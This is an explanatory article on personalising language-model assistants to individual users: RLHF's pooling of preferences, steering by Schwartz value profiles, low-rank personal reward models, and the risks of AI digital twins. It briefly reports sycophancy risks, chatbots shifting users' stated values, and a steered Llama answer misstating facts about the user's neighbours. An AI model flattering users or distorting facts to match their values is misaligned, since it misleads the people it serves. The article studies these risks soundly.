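# Personal AI assistants aligned to individual users, and the risks of AI digital twins

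## What it means to align an assistant to one person

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. By default, they behave in much the same way towards everyone because their developers train them on judgements from many people. Personalised alignment instead fits a model's behaviour to one user's values and preferences. The personal data used for this can also be used to build a digital twin, an AI system that answers or acts as a particular real person would.

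### Training on everyone's choices at once

After its first training on text, a language model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Several further stages of training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turn such a model into an assistant.

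RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a separate reward model to predict those choices. They then generate many answers with the language model, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Most reward models rest on an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer *a* has a hidden score *u(a)*, and a person picks *a* over *b* with probability

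P(*a* over *b*) = e^*u(a)* / (e^*u(a)* + e^*u(b)*).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula does not account for who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and illustrates it with an imaginary chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

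Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, with enough data and with pairs of answers drawn evenly, a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another one. Under Borda, an old voting rule, the winner can be an option that everyone finds tolerable but only a few like best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and the other three rank blue over red over green. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best.

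Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) found in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a pooled model isn't guaranteed to do well even on average. A single reward model fitted to people who disagree describes what they call a "mythical user". They measured the damage by dividing the best average satisfaction any model could reach by the average the trained model reaches. If each person contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below roughly β/2, where β is how reliably people choose the answer they like better. Standard RLHF can do far worse, with a ratio that grows exponentially in β when training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does. These are worst cases over all conceivable populations, so they don't measure how badly any particular assistant serves its users.

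A few raters can supply much of the feedback used to train a model. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, complained of a "tyranny of the crowdworker": in one well-known project about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data, and in another the top five contractors supplied half. Those figures come from the early days of RLHF. Developers now also use feedback from AI models, in proportions they don't publish, but Lambert's latest edition (November 2026) still describes professional workforces as the source of the preference data for the most popular models.

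*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of the resulting mismatch. In the study, 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between answers that leaned towards traditional or secular values, and towards security or self-expression. In every country, people's scores spread widely around a balanced middle. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive region, which contained 41% of the people's scores. An AI judge placed the models' answers and was right 80–91% of the time on answers with known labels, so the models' exact positions are somewhat uncertain, but the pattern is too lopsided for the judge's errors to account for it.

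Their study also found a problem that starts before any pooling. Raters can only pick from the answers a model shows them, and sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one just 15% of the time. A grieving user who wants comfort from her faith can't express that if all four answers are secular. Simply asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Anyone who wants to learn one person's tastes faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

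Averaging raters' judgments helps on questions with a right answer, where disagreement is mostly error. Differences between raters matter more for advice, taste and moral questions, and for these *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) concludes that developers should stop aiming at the average user.

### Preferences, values and interests

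Fitting a model to one person requires deciding which facts about that person should count, such as their preferences, values or interests. This choice is easy to overlook when developers pool many people's data. Preferences are the answers a person picks. Values are the priorities behind those picks, such as how much weight the person gives to security or to helping others across many situations. Interests are what is good for the person, whether or not they pick it.

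Suppose a woman types: "My brother wants to borrow $2,000. What should I tell him?" The assistant offers several answers, and she picks the one that tells her she needn't decide tonight, because it is short and kind and she is tired. A system that learned only from her picks would get better at helping her put things off. On a questionnaire, she would rank family far above her own financial security, so an answer fitted to her values would help her find the money. But her rent is due next week, and the loan would leave her unable to pay it. A smaller loan or a refusal would probably be better for her.

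*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons to distrust the preferences that people reveal by their behaviour. People want things that harm them, for instance out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to hardship and learn to ask for little. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a record of choices doesn't show what caused them. A person who keeps putting career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others.

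One approach tries to align an assistant to the values behind a user's choices. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, argue that values are stable across situations and so can guide a model through requests it has never seen from that user. They measure values with a questionnaire from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which produces a value profile, a list of scores for how much a person prioritises each of a fixed set of values. Gabriel uses "values" for what a person or society holds to be morally right, but Schwartz uses it for motives that are neither good nor bad in themselves, and a profile can put power or status at the top. A model that follows such a profile faithfully may still give advice that is bad for the user or for the people around her.

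Interests are the hardest of the three to work with. Clicks don't record them, and a company invites criticism if it claims to know better than its users what is good for them. Gabriel replies that people disagree less about this than one might think, since most accept health, security and social relationships as parts of a good life. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tries to take all these considerations into account together. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) directs the model to attend to a user's immediate desires and deeper goals, her right to decide matters within her own life, and her long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In the loan case, that would presumably mean mentioning the rent and then helping with whatever she decides. The document states an intention and leaves the model to judge how to weigh these considerations.

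Developers can collect millions of preferences from ordinary use and learn about values through a questionnaire, but they have no comparable source of data on users' interests.

### Where the fitting happens

Developers can adapt a model to a user at five places:

- The developer or the user can write her tastes, or her whole value profile, into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers.
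- The system can store facts and past conversations between sessions and bring back the relevant ones, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now do according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).
- Software can add a chosen set of numbers to the model's internal activations, the intermediate results of its calculations, and so push its answers towards some trait while it writes (researchers call this activation steering).
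- Developers can leave the main model untouched and train a small add-on for it, often with a method called LoRA, which they attach when a given user or trait calls for it.
- They can train a reward model for each user on that person's own choices, or, in low-rank versions, share most of the reward model between users and keep only a short per-user term for each.

These can be combined freely. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained an add-on for each value rather than for each person, so any number of users can share one. Sharing matters because one user supplies so little data. *FleetPilot* (2026), which describes a steering method, notes that models that learn from pooled feedback blur conflicting tastes, while a separate model for each user has too few examples to learn from reliably.

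Where an assistant stores information about a user also affects how much control she keeps. She can read a written instruction and change it if it is wrong about her, but she can't find such errors by reading a vector of numbers or a set of trained weights.

Systems can also differ in what they adapt to. Kirk and colleagues distinguish adapting to a user's ideology or values, to her preferred style (length, formality, technicality), and to facts about her. An assistant that remembers a nut allergy raises fewer worries than one that adjusts its politics to match hers, even if both store the information in the same kind of memory.

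### Assistant, twin and persona chatbot

A personalised assistant speaks to its user in its own voice. Two other products speak as somebody else, and people often confuse all three.

| Product | Speaks as | What it needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised assistant | Itself | Data about its user | Answers that serve the user |
| Digital twin | A particular real person | Data from that person | Fidelity: answers that match the person's own |
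| Persona chatbot of a public figure | The figure, in name or manner | Often just a name and a description | A convincing or entertaining performance |

The idea of an AI twin predates the term's current popularity. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) described algorithms trained on one person's data to simulate how that person would behave in new situations. Its clearest examples were chess engines that play like a particular human player. The paper distinguished these simulations, which can respond to new situations, from deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of a fixed performance.

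A persona chatbot may involve no such training. A general model has already learned from a good deal of text about any celebrity, so telling it to answer as that celebrity is often enough to get plausible answers. They may be no more than plausible, since no one has necessarily checked them against what the person thinks. The difference between a persona chatbot and a twin is one of degree, and a chatbot that draws on hours of interviews and aims at accuracy is closer to a twin.

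An assistant and a digital twin can use identical data about a person. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) gives an example of what an assistant might store about a user: they have an MBA and five years in consulting, complained that an explanation of quantum computing was "too theoretical", and tend to choose practical tips over historical background. The assistant infers that the user will prefer an explanation of blockchain as a shared digital notebook to one about cryptographic hashing. A model given the same data and told to write as this user can produce the kind of complaint the user would make next.

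The two uses lead to different behavior when the person has a weakness. Suppose the woman with the brother has a long record of giving in to her family and regretting it. An assistant with access to that record can point this out to her, while a faithful twin answering her brother's messages would give in. So permission for one use shouldn't count as permission for the other. Someone who lets an assistant remember her emails has not agreed to a system that writes them.

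### Three parties and what each can lose

Companies build and run these systems. Three groups of people have a stake in them: the user, who talks to the system; the depicted person, whom a twin or persona chatbot represents; and others who hear or are affected by what the system says.

According to Kirk and colleagues, the main dangers of a personalised model for its users are that they may come to depend on it, and that it may reinforce their existing biases or profile them based on crude assumptions. Another danger is sycophancy, where the model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Users of a twin or persona chatbot may also mistake its words for the real person's, or give those words an authority the real person never gave them.

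The depicted person could lose reputation, income and control over what appears in her name. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine an online course that offers students a model of each teaching assistant. Students may think less of the real teacher if her model is rude, and the college may need fewer hours from her if it is good. A job applicant could also rehearse dozens of times against a model of the interviewer until he finds the answers that please her most. Disclosure means telling users that they are talking to an AI, or who made it and why. It protects against deception but does little to prevent these harms, because nobody in these cases mistakes the model for the person.

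Other people often have no say at all. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes the people the model acts for from third parties, whose interests the model should still weigh. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that models trained to satisfy their users' preferences may harm society, and asks whether developers should consider only the user or also account for other people's goals and well-being. Personalisation makes that question more pressing, because an assistant that fits one person more closely may serve her in ways that harm someone else. If the woman asks for help pressing her brother to repay an old debt, for example, he may fare worse when the assistant is better adapted to her.

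One person can also fill more than one of these roles. A woman who sets up a twin of herself to handle her messages is the depicted person, and she has consented. When her brother writes to her about the loan, he is the user. He may believe that she replied herself, and her consent does not cover him.

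## Steering a model by a values questionnaire

The most direct way to learn a person's values is to ask her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored people's values with Schwartz's questionnaire, then tried several ways of making a language model's advice follow the scores. Such a system can adapt to a user from her first message, whereas a reward model for an individual user can't adapt until she has made some choices.

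### The questionnaire and its scores

The questionnaire is based on a theory Schwartz published in 1992. He defined basic values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and guide people's decisions. He arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so people who care about one tend to care about the next, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone choosing between working all weekend and helping a friend move house can't fully pursue both achievement and benevolence, Schwartz's name for caring about the people close to you.

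Because the circle is continuous, the number of values depends on where researchers divide it. Schwartz began with ten. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19 and tests the finer division on 6,059 people in ten countries. The finer division can matter when predicting opinions. Security covers both a person's own safety and the stability of society, but in Italy, Spain and Germany only concern for society's stability predicted whether people thought immigration had bad consequences. The 19 values fall into four groups: openness to change (such as independence and novelty), conservation (security, tradition, conformity), self-enhancement (achievement, power) and self-transcendence (care for others, tolerance, protecting nature).

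The current Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The average of the three ratings is the raw score for that value. Researchers then subtract the respondent's average across all the values, because some people rate nearly everything highly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) explains that someone who answers 5 throughout has expressed the same priorities as someone who answers 3 throughout. After this adjustment, a positive score means that the respondent rates a value above her average, and a negative score means that she rates it below her average, not that she dislikes it. For example, a woman who gives achievement 4 out of 6 but averages 4.5 overall scores −0.5.

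### Choosing two values for each question

Most questions touch only a few of the 19 values. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, a separate language model reads the question and rates each value's relevance, *r*, as 0 (irrelevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 1 (central). The system multiplies this rating by the user's centred score, *u*:

*s* = *u* × *r*

It then picks the two values with the highest *s*. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a better-paid one at a young company. With broad value names for simplicity, the calculation might look like this:

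| Value | User's score *u* | Relevance *r* | Product *s* | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Steers it |
| Self-direction | +0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | Steers it |
| Benevolence | +0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | None |
| Achievement | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | The model plays it down |

This user cares slightly more about benevolence than self-direction, but benevolence is less relevant to the job offer, so self-direction ranks second. The answer should focus on the risk to her income and how much freedom the new job would give her, with less emphasis on the chance to impress people. Applied literally, the rule could fail for someone who rates every relevant value below their own average, because those values would have negative products and an irrelevant value, with a product of 0, would rank above them.

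A question that involves no values, such as a request for a fact, gets no steering. Personal dilemmas are also a small part of what people type into chatbots. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice among 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In 23 of those requests, central values from different groups conflicted. The count excludes conflicts that emerge later in a conversation.

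### Three ways to steer the answer

The simplest method is targeted prompting. The system adds an instruction that names the two chosen values, briefly defines them and tells the model that this person strongly values them. The instruction also names up to two relevant values with negative scores and tells the model to give them less weight. Similar prompting hasn't always worked. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that adding the name of a relevant value to a question moved models' answers less than adding the name of an unrelated one. But Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, shifted an open model's text towards chosen values with a prompt alone.

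Activation steering changes the model's activations in some of its layers, the successive stages of its calculations. For each value, Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected about 137 pairs of short pieces of advice, one of which strongly expressed the value while the other didn't. They ran the model on both, compared the activations and extracted the main direction in which they differed. That direction is the value's steering vector. While the model writes an answer, the system adds the vectors for the user's two values, *v*₁ and *v*₂, to the activations *h* in several middle layers:

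*h* ← *h* + α(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

The constant α sets the steering strength. The researchers steered the model by only two values, partly because adding more vectors weakened the effect of each and made the answers less coherent.

The third method trains a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter for each value. The adapter corrects some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. LoRA saves space by building each correction from two thin matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in these experiments, a typical weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and the two thin matrices used to correct it hold about 131,000 in total.

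Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained these adapters with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but defines an answer's hidden score through the language model itself:

*u(a)* = *c* × log(*p(a)* / *p*₀*(a)*)

Here *p(a)* is the probability that the model in training would write answer *a*, *p*₀*(a)* is the probability under the frozen original, and *c* is a constant that controls how close the model stays to the original. This *u* is unrelated to a user's value score. Relative to the original model, training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. For the benevolence adapter, the chosen answers are the ones that express benevolence. When a user's question calls for two values, the system combines the adapters for those values.

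### What the experiment found

Language models wrote 1,501 first-person dilemmas, each setting two values from different groups against each other. The user profiles came from 959 people in the US who had filled in the questionnaire for a separate study. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 of these profiles, eight for each value that could rank highest, so that they differed from one another as much as possible. They held back 132 dilemmas for the final test and generated an answer to each one for every profile, giving 20,064 answers per method.

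They compared the methods with three baselines: the model given no information about the user; the model given her age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity; and the model given her full value profile in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The alignment score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's own scores, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma. A score of 1 means the answer ranked those values in the same order as the user did, and 0 means no correlation between the two rankings. Another AI judge scored from 1 to 5 how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation.

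| Method | Alignment, Llama 3.1 8B | Logic, Llama | Alignment, Qwen3-8B | Logic, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.07 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 | 0.08 | 4.01 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 2.90 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 | 3.24 |
| Activation steering and targeted prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 | 2.74 |
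| LoRA adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| LoRA adapters and targeted prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 3.30 |

Researchers often use demographic facts to make a model answer like a particular sort of person, but here those facts contributed almost nothing and gave very little information about what the individual cared about.

Adapters combined with the targeted prompt produced the best alignment on both models but lowered logic scores somewhat. Training 19 adapters is harder to justify on Qwen, a Chinese open model, because the prompt alone achieved most of the improvement in alignment and preserved reasoning slightly better. Activation steering with the prompt lowered Qwen's logic score below 3, the level defined as adequate in the judge's instructions. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for which the researchers could test only prompts, the targeted prompt scored 0.35, the full profile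 0.21 and demographics 0.07. All three models are small and well behind the best models of late 2026, which may follow a long profile better.

### Why two values worked better than nineteen

The full-profile prompt contains everything in the targeted prompt and more, yet it produced worse alignment on all three models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to dilution, because the model gets 19 values with definitions and has to identify which ones the question involves. In one of their examples, the user asked whether to take a six-month artistic residency away from home. Given the full profile, the model brought in "societal security", which has little to do with the choice, and apparently interpreted "face", which means public reputation, as face-to-face relationships.

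Another result suggests that choosing two values explains only part of the targeted prompt's advantage. Removing the clause that names the user's lower priorities reduced alignment under that prompt from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as the full profile achieved in the main test. The comparison is rough because the smaller test used half as many answers. Still, much of the advantage seems to come from telling the model which value the user would sacrifice. A dilemma is a conflict between values, and a model told only that the user prizes independence can still try to accommodate all the others.

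### Why self-enhancement scored lowest

Alignment was poorest for people whose top value was power, achievement or wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that this is because developers train assistants by default to be cautious and considerate, which makes them easier to steer towards care for others than towards status or dominance.

Their figures for individual values support part of this explanation. With no information about the user, Llama's alignment averaged about 0.01 for people who put a self-enhancement value (achievement, dominance or resources) first, and 0.21 for those who put a self-transcendence value first. The strongest method raised these averages to 0.44 and 0.57. The self-enhancement group gained slightly more but still finished lower because it started lower. "Hardest to steer" is therefore a little misleading for that method, since the answers moved at least as far for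 this group as for others. People who put their personal security first started and finished nearly as low, which suggests that the model's default answers are biased against looking after oneself more generally.

The AI judge may have had the same leaning. It was instructed to ignore which side an answer took, but under targeted prompting it scored answers steered towards social values higher for logic (3.86) than those steered towards personal values (3.68).

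The residency example shows what overcoming the default can involve. The user coordinated medicine deliveries for three elderly neighbours and took the late-evening feeds for his sister's newborn twins. He ranked achievement, self-direction and control of resources highly. Llama recommended that he stay when given no information about him or only his demographics, and that he go under every method that used his values. That may have been right for him, but he had written that if he left, others could step in, though "it would be a scramble" and some real harm might follow. Llama's answer to the targeted prompt nevertheless included the claim that there seemed to be "arrangements in place to manage their needs". The model was supposed to change how much weight it gave the neighbours, but it also misstated the facts about them. Stored profiles can also make assistants agree too readily, and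 a high alignment score doesn't reveal either problem.

### Who judged the answers

None of the 959 people saw an answer written for their profile. The alignment scores came from one AI model judging another's text, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran two more studies to compare the AI judges with human readers.

In one study, 51 people rated how strongly answers emphasised particular values. For the two values that the system had chosen, their ratings averaged 4.44 out of 6 for ordinary answers and 4.62 for answers from the targeted prompt. Their ratings of other values hardly changed, so the prompt had its intended effect, but a reader would barely notice it. The alignment score nearly tripled on Llama despite this small difference, probably because the score depends on rank order, and small changes can reorder values that an answer expresses about equally. Individual ratings by the AI judge and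 by people correlated moderately, at 0.48. People did not rate the values in answers from activation steering or the adapters, so the highest alignment scores in the table are based only on the AI judge's ratings.

The adapters did better in the other study. Its 52 readers rated answers from the adapters with the targeted prompt at 3.88 for logic, compared with 4.10 for ordinary answers. The AI judge had rated the same steered answers lower, at 3.41.

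Participants in both studies had filled in the values questionnaire, but the researchers told them to set aside whether they agreed with the advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that users' own judgments would mix value fit with other qualities of an answer. That is a fair reason to measure value fit separately, but the experiments therefore can't show whether users preferred the steered advice or would have been better off following it.

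### Whether values hold still

The case for steering by values depends on values being steadier than everyday preferences. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The two scores for each value correlated at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.75 for personality traits. But values were more stable among people who cared more about them. The average correlation was 0.77 near the top of the importance range and about 0.35 near the bottom. For power over resources, it fell from 0.92 at the top to 0.25 at the bottom.

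The two values that steer an answer are usually among the user's highest, so their scores should be less likely to change. But the clause about lower priorities, which seems to produce much of the targeted prompt's advantage, relies on the scores most likely to change. Measurement error adds to the problem, because each score rests on just three questions. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* cites consistency figures for single values in a Chinese sample that range from 0.43, which is poor, to 0.83. Scores for the four broad groups are more dependable, but steering by them would lose the detail of the 19 values.

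*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists leaving school, marrying, becoming a parent and retiring among the likely causes of value change in adults. People often want advice at these times, when an old values profile is least likely to fit them.

Talking to a chatbot can also shift the scores. Rahman and colleagues had 150 US adults discuss someone else's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while 50 others read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots had instructions not to make recommendations or promote any values. Immediately afterwards, self-enhancement scores had risen by 0.54 to 0.59 points more in the chatbot groups than among the readers. The difference had faded by the next task. The conversations also took longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the effect. In the job-offer example, a rise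 of that size would lift achievement from −0.5 to just above zero, and the system would stop playing it down.

If a company gives the questionnaire before any conversation, the chatbot can't influence the answers, but few users will want to answer 57 questions. The company could instead infer values from what users tell the chatbot, but it might then measure priorities that the conversation had just changed. *AI and My Values (2026)* studied how people react when a chatbot infers their values this way.

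### Whether people want their values reflected back

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), with 121 people in the US and UK. Each participant filled in a shorter version of the questionnaire, then read eight dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who ranked benevolence above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The second recommended it because turning up is good for one's reputation. The third recommended staying home but still appealed to benevolence, arguing that a good friend doesn't overextend herself.

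Participants most often said they would consult the adviser that used their values to argue for the opposite choice, which got 40% of selections. The adviser that matched both their values and the choice those values favoured got 31%, and the remaining adviser got 29%. The 31% adviser is the closest to what Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system aims for. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view in terms they accept.

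A more mundane explanation also fits. The researchers inferred each participant's favoured choice from the questionnaire, and two of the three advisers always recommended that choice. Anyone who leaned the other way had only one adviser who agreed with them. If so, some of the 40% reflects how poorly a values questionnaire predicts what people want in a particular case. That would be a problem for any system that turns a profile into a recommendation, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompts required the model to take a clear side.

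Participants were less willing to use the advisers when the advisers had more control. They declined all three in 12% of cases when they only had to consult one, in 27% when it would draft a message for them, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. Those with the most pronounced priorities declined drafts more often than those with the least pronounced (41% against 16%), although their profiles would give a steering system the most information to use.

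People who do accept such advice may find it unusually convincing. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that the profile that lets an assistant address a user's priorities would also help a seller or a political campaign write messages to persuade her. They don't think any change to the method can remove this risk, because it comes from the same ability that makes the advice personal. Instead, they ask companies to get consent that users can withdraw, and to tell people when an answer has been fitted to their values.

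## Learning a user's preferences from a few choices

A developer can infer what a user likes from the answers she picks, without asking about her values. Ordinary RLHF learns this way from many people's choices, but one person makes too few to train her own reward model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a model trained on a single simulated user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its best performance. Low-rank personal reward models are designed to need a few dozen at most, because users share most of the model.

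### A shared model with personal weights

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so its formula has a shorter form:

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Here *r* is the reward, the hidden score of an answer, and σ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of 3 gives about 95%, and a gap of −3 gives about 5%.

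Ordinary RLHF uses one reward function *r* for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. An assistant that always gives the majority's answer displeases 49% of its users every time. If it gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it, it displeases everyone about half the time. It can do better only if it knows which user is asking.

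A low-rank model gives each user *u* a reward of her own:

*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *e*(*x*, *y*)ᵀ *V* *w*ᵤ

The prompt is *x* and the answer is *y*. The embedding *e*(*x*, *y*) is a list of numbers that a pretrained model computes from the two texts. *V* is a table with one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each shared feature. Multiplying the embedding by *V* gives the answer's score on each feature. (The raised T turns the embedding from a column into a row so that the multiplication works.) The last term, *w*ᵤ, holds the user's weights, which measure how much she likes or dislikes each feature. Her reward for the answer is the sum of its feature scores, each multiplied by her weight for that feature.

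In the experiments below, the embedding usually has 4,096 entries. With eight features, *V* contains 32,768 numbers that all users share, and each user adds just eight. "Low-rank" refers to this small number of features.

Suppose two people ask whether to lend a brother $2,000, and the model scores each answer on two features, practical detail and reassurance. Answer A sets out a repayment plan and scores (2, 0). Answer B is comforting but vague, and scores (0, 2).

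| | Weights | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | (1, −0.5) | 2 | −1 | 0.95 |
| User 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Average of the two | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Both users have firm and opposite opinions, but a model with their average weights is indifferent.

In practice, the features have no names, because training finds whichever columns of *V* best explain the recorded choices. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes *V* and fits only her weights, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Because the features are fixed, the fitting cannot get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one, and it takes almost no computing power. But the weights can only represent preferences that the features capture. If nothing in *V* distinguishes a joke from a solemn remark, the model cannot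 learn that a user likes jokes, however many choices she makes.

### PReF, reward features and LoRe

Three research groups published versions of this design in 2025. They differ in how they learn the features, how they question a new user and which weights they allow.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), starts from a large table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Each entry records which answer the user chose. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few patterns that account for most of the table, and training then refines them. After each choice a new user makes, PReF selects the next question by finding the pair of answers whose outcome is most uncertain given the user's earlier choices. In simulations, 15 questions selected this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

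Shenfeld and colleagues then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. The features came from simulated users with tastes in seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. The volunteer then chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised revision of it for 15 further prompts. Volunteers chose the revision 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The paper's abstract mentions ten answers per user, but this result used 15.

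The test did not compare the personalised answers with answers revised to suit the average volunteer. If most of these scientists liked concise, confident prose, revising every answer in that direction would also have beaten GPT-4o, with no knowledge of any individual. Some volunteers chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. This could be because PReF learned some people's tastes better than others', or because it learned one common taste that some volunteers didn't share.

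Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call their version a reward-feature model. They retrained an entire small language model to produce the features and told it during training which rater had made each choice. They used simulated raters so that they could control how much the raters disagreed. Each simulated rater liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, including its length and number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new simulated user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than chance, though both are now old. Performance improved slightly with 30 choices or more.

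In one comparison, the researchers trained the features without distinguishing between raters, then fitted new weights to those features for each user. This did no better than the ordinary pooled model, apparently because training on pooled choices had discarded the information that distinguished one simulated user from another.

Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how much a model's measured error can differ from its error on the whole population. Collecting more choices from the same raters lowers the bound only to a certain level, and lowering it further requires more raters. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when every choice comes from a different rater. Developers would therefore do better to spread the choices they collect across many raters, at least for learning the shared features.

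The third version is LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling and unrelated to the LoRA adapters used for steering by values. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. A user's reward is then a weighted average of the feature scores, which limits the tastes that the model can express. If one answer scores higher than another on every feature, LoRe predicts that every user prefers it. Neither user in the example above fits, because each has a negative weight. LoRe can represent such users by learning two opposite features, such as "reassuring" and "not reassuring", but that uses two columns of *V* where one would do. With only one feature, every user gets a weight of 1 and the model can't personalise.

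| Method | Weights it allows | Choices per new user | Whose choices tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Any, with a penalty on large ones | 15 in the human test | Simulated users, then 28 volunteers |
| Reward features | Any | 10 to 50 | Simulated users and other reward models |
| LoRe | Zero or more, adding up to one | About 4 to 50 | Simulated users, 40 paid raters, PRISM participants |

LoRe had the best published evidence from a large and varied group of real people. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 participants from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of PRISM choices after about four examples per person, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. PReF's results on PRISM are weaker evidence, because its table requires several people to judge the same pair of answers, and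 each PRISM participant had their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues supplied the missing judgments by having GPT-4o guess from each participant's profile which answer that person would choose.

### The bug behind LoRe's figures

In a footnote to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report that they couldn't reproduce LoRe's published accuracies. Private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that a bug in the released code had affected those figures.

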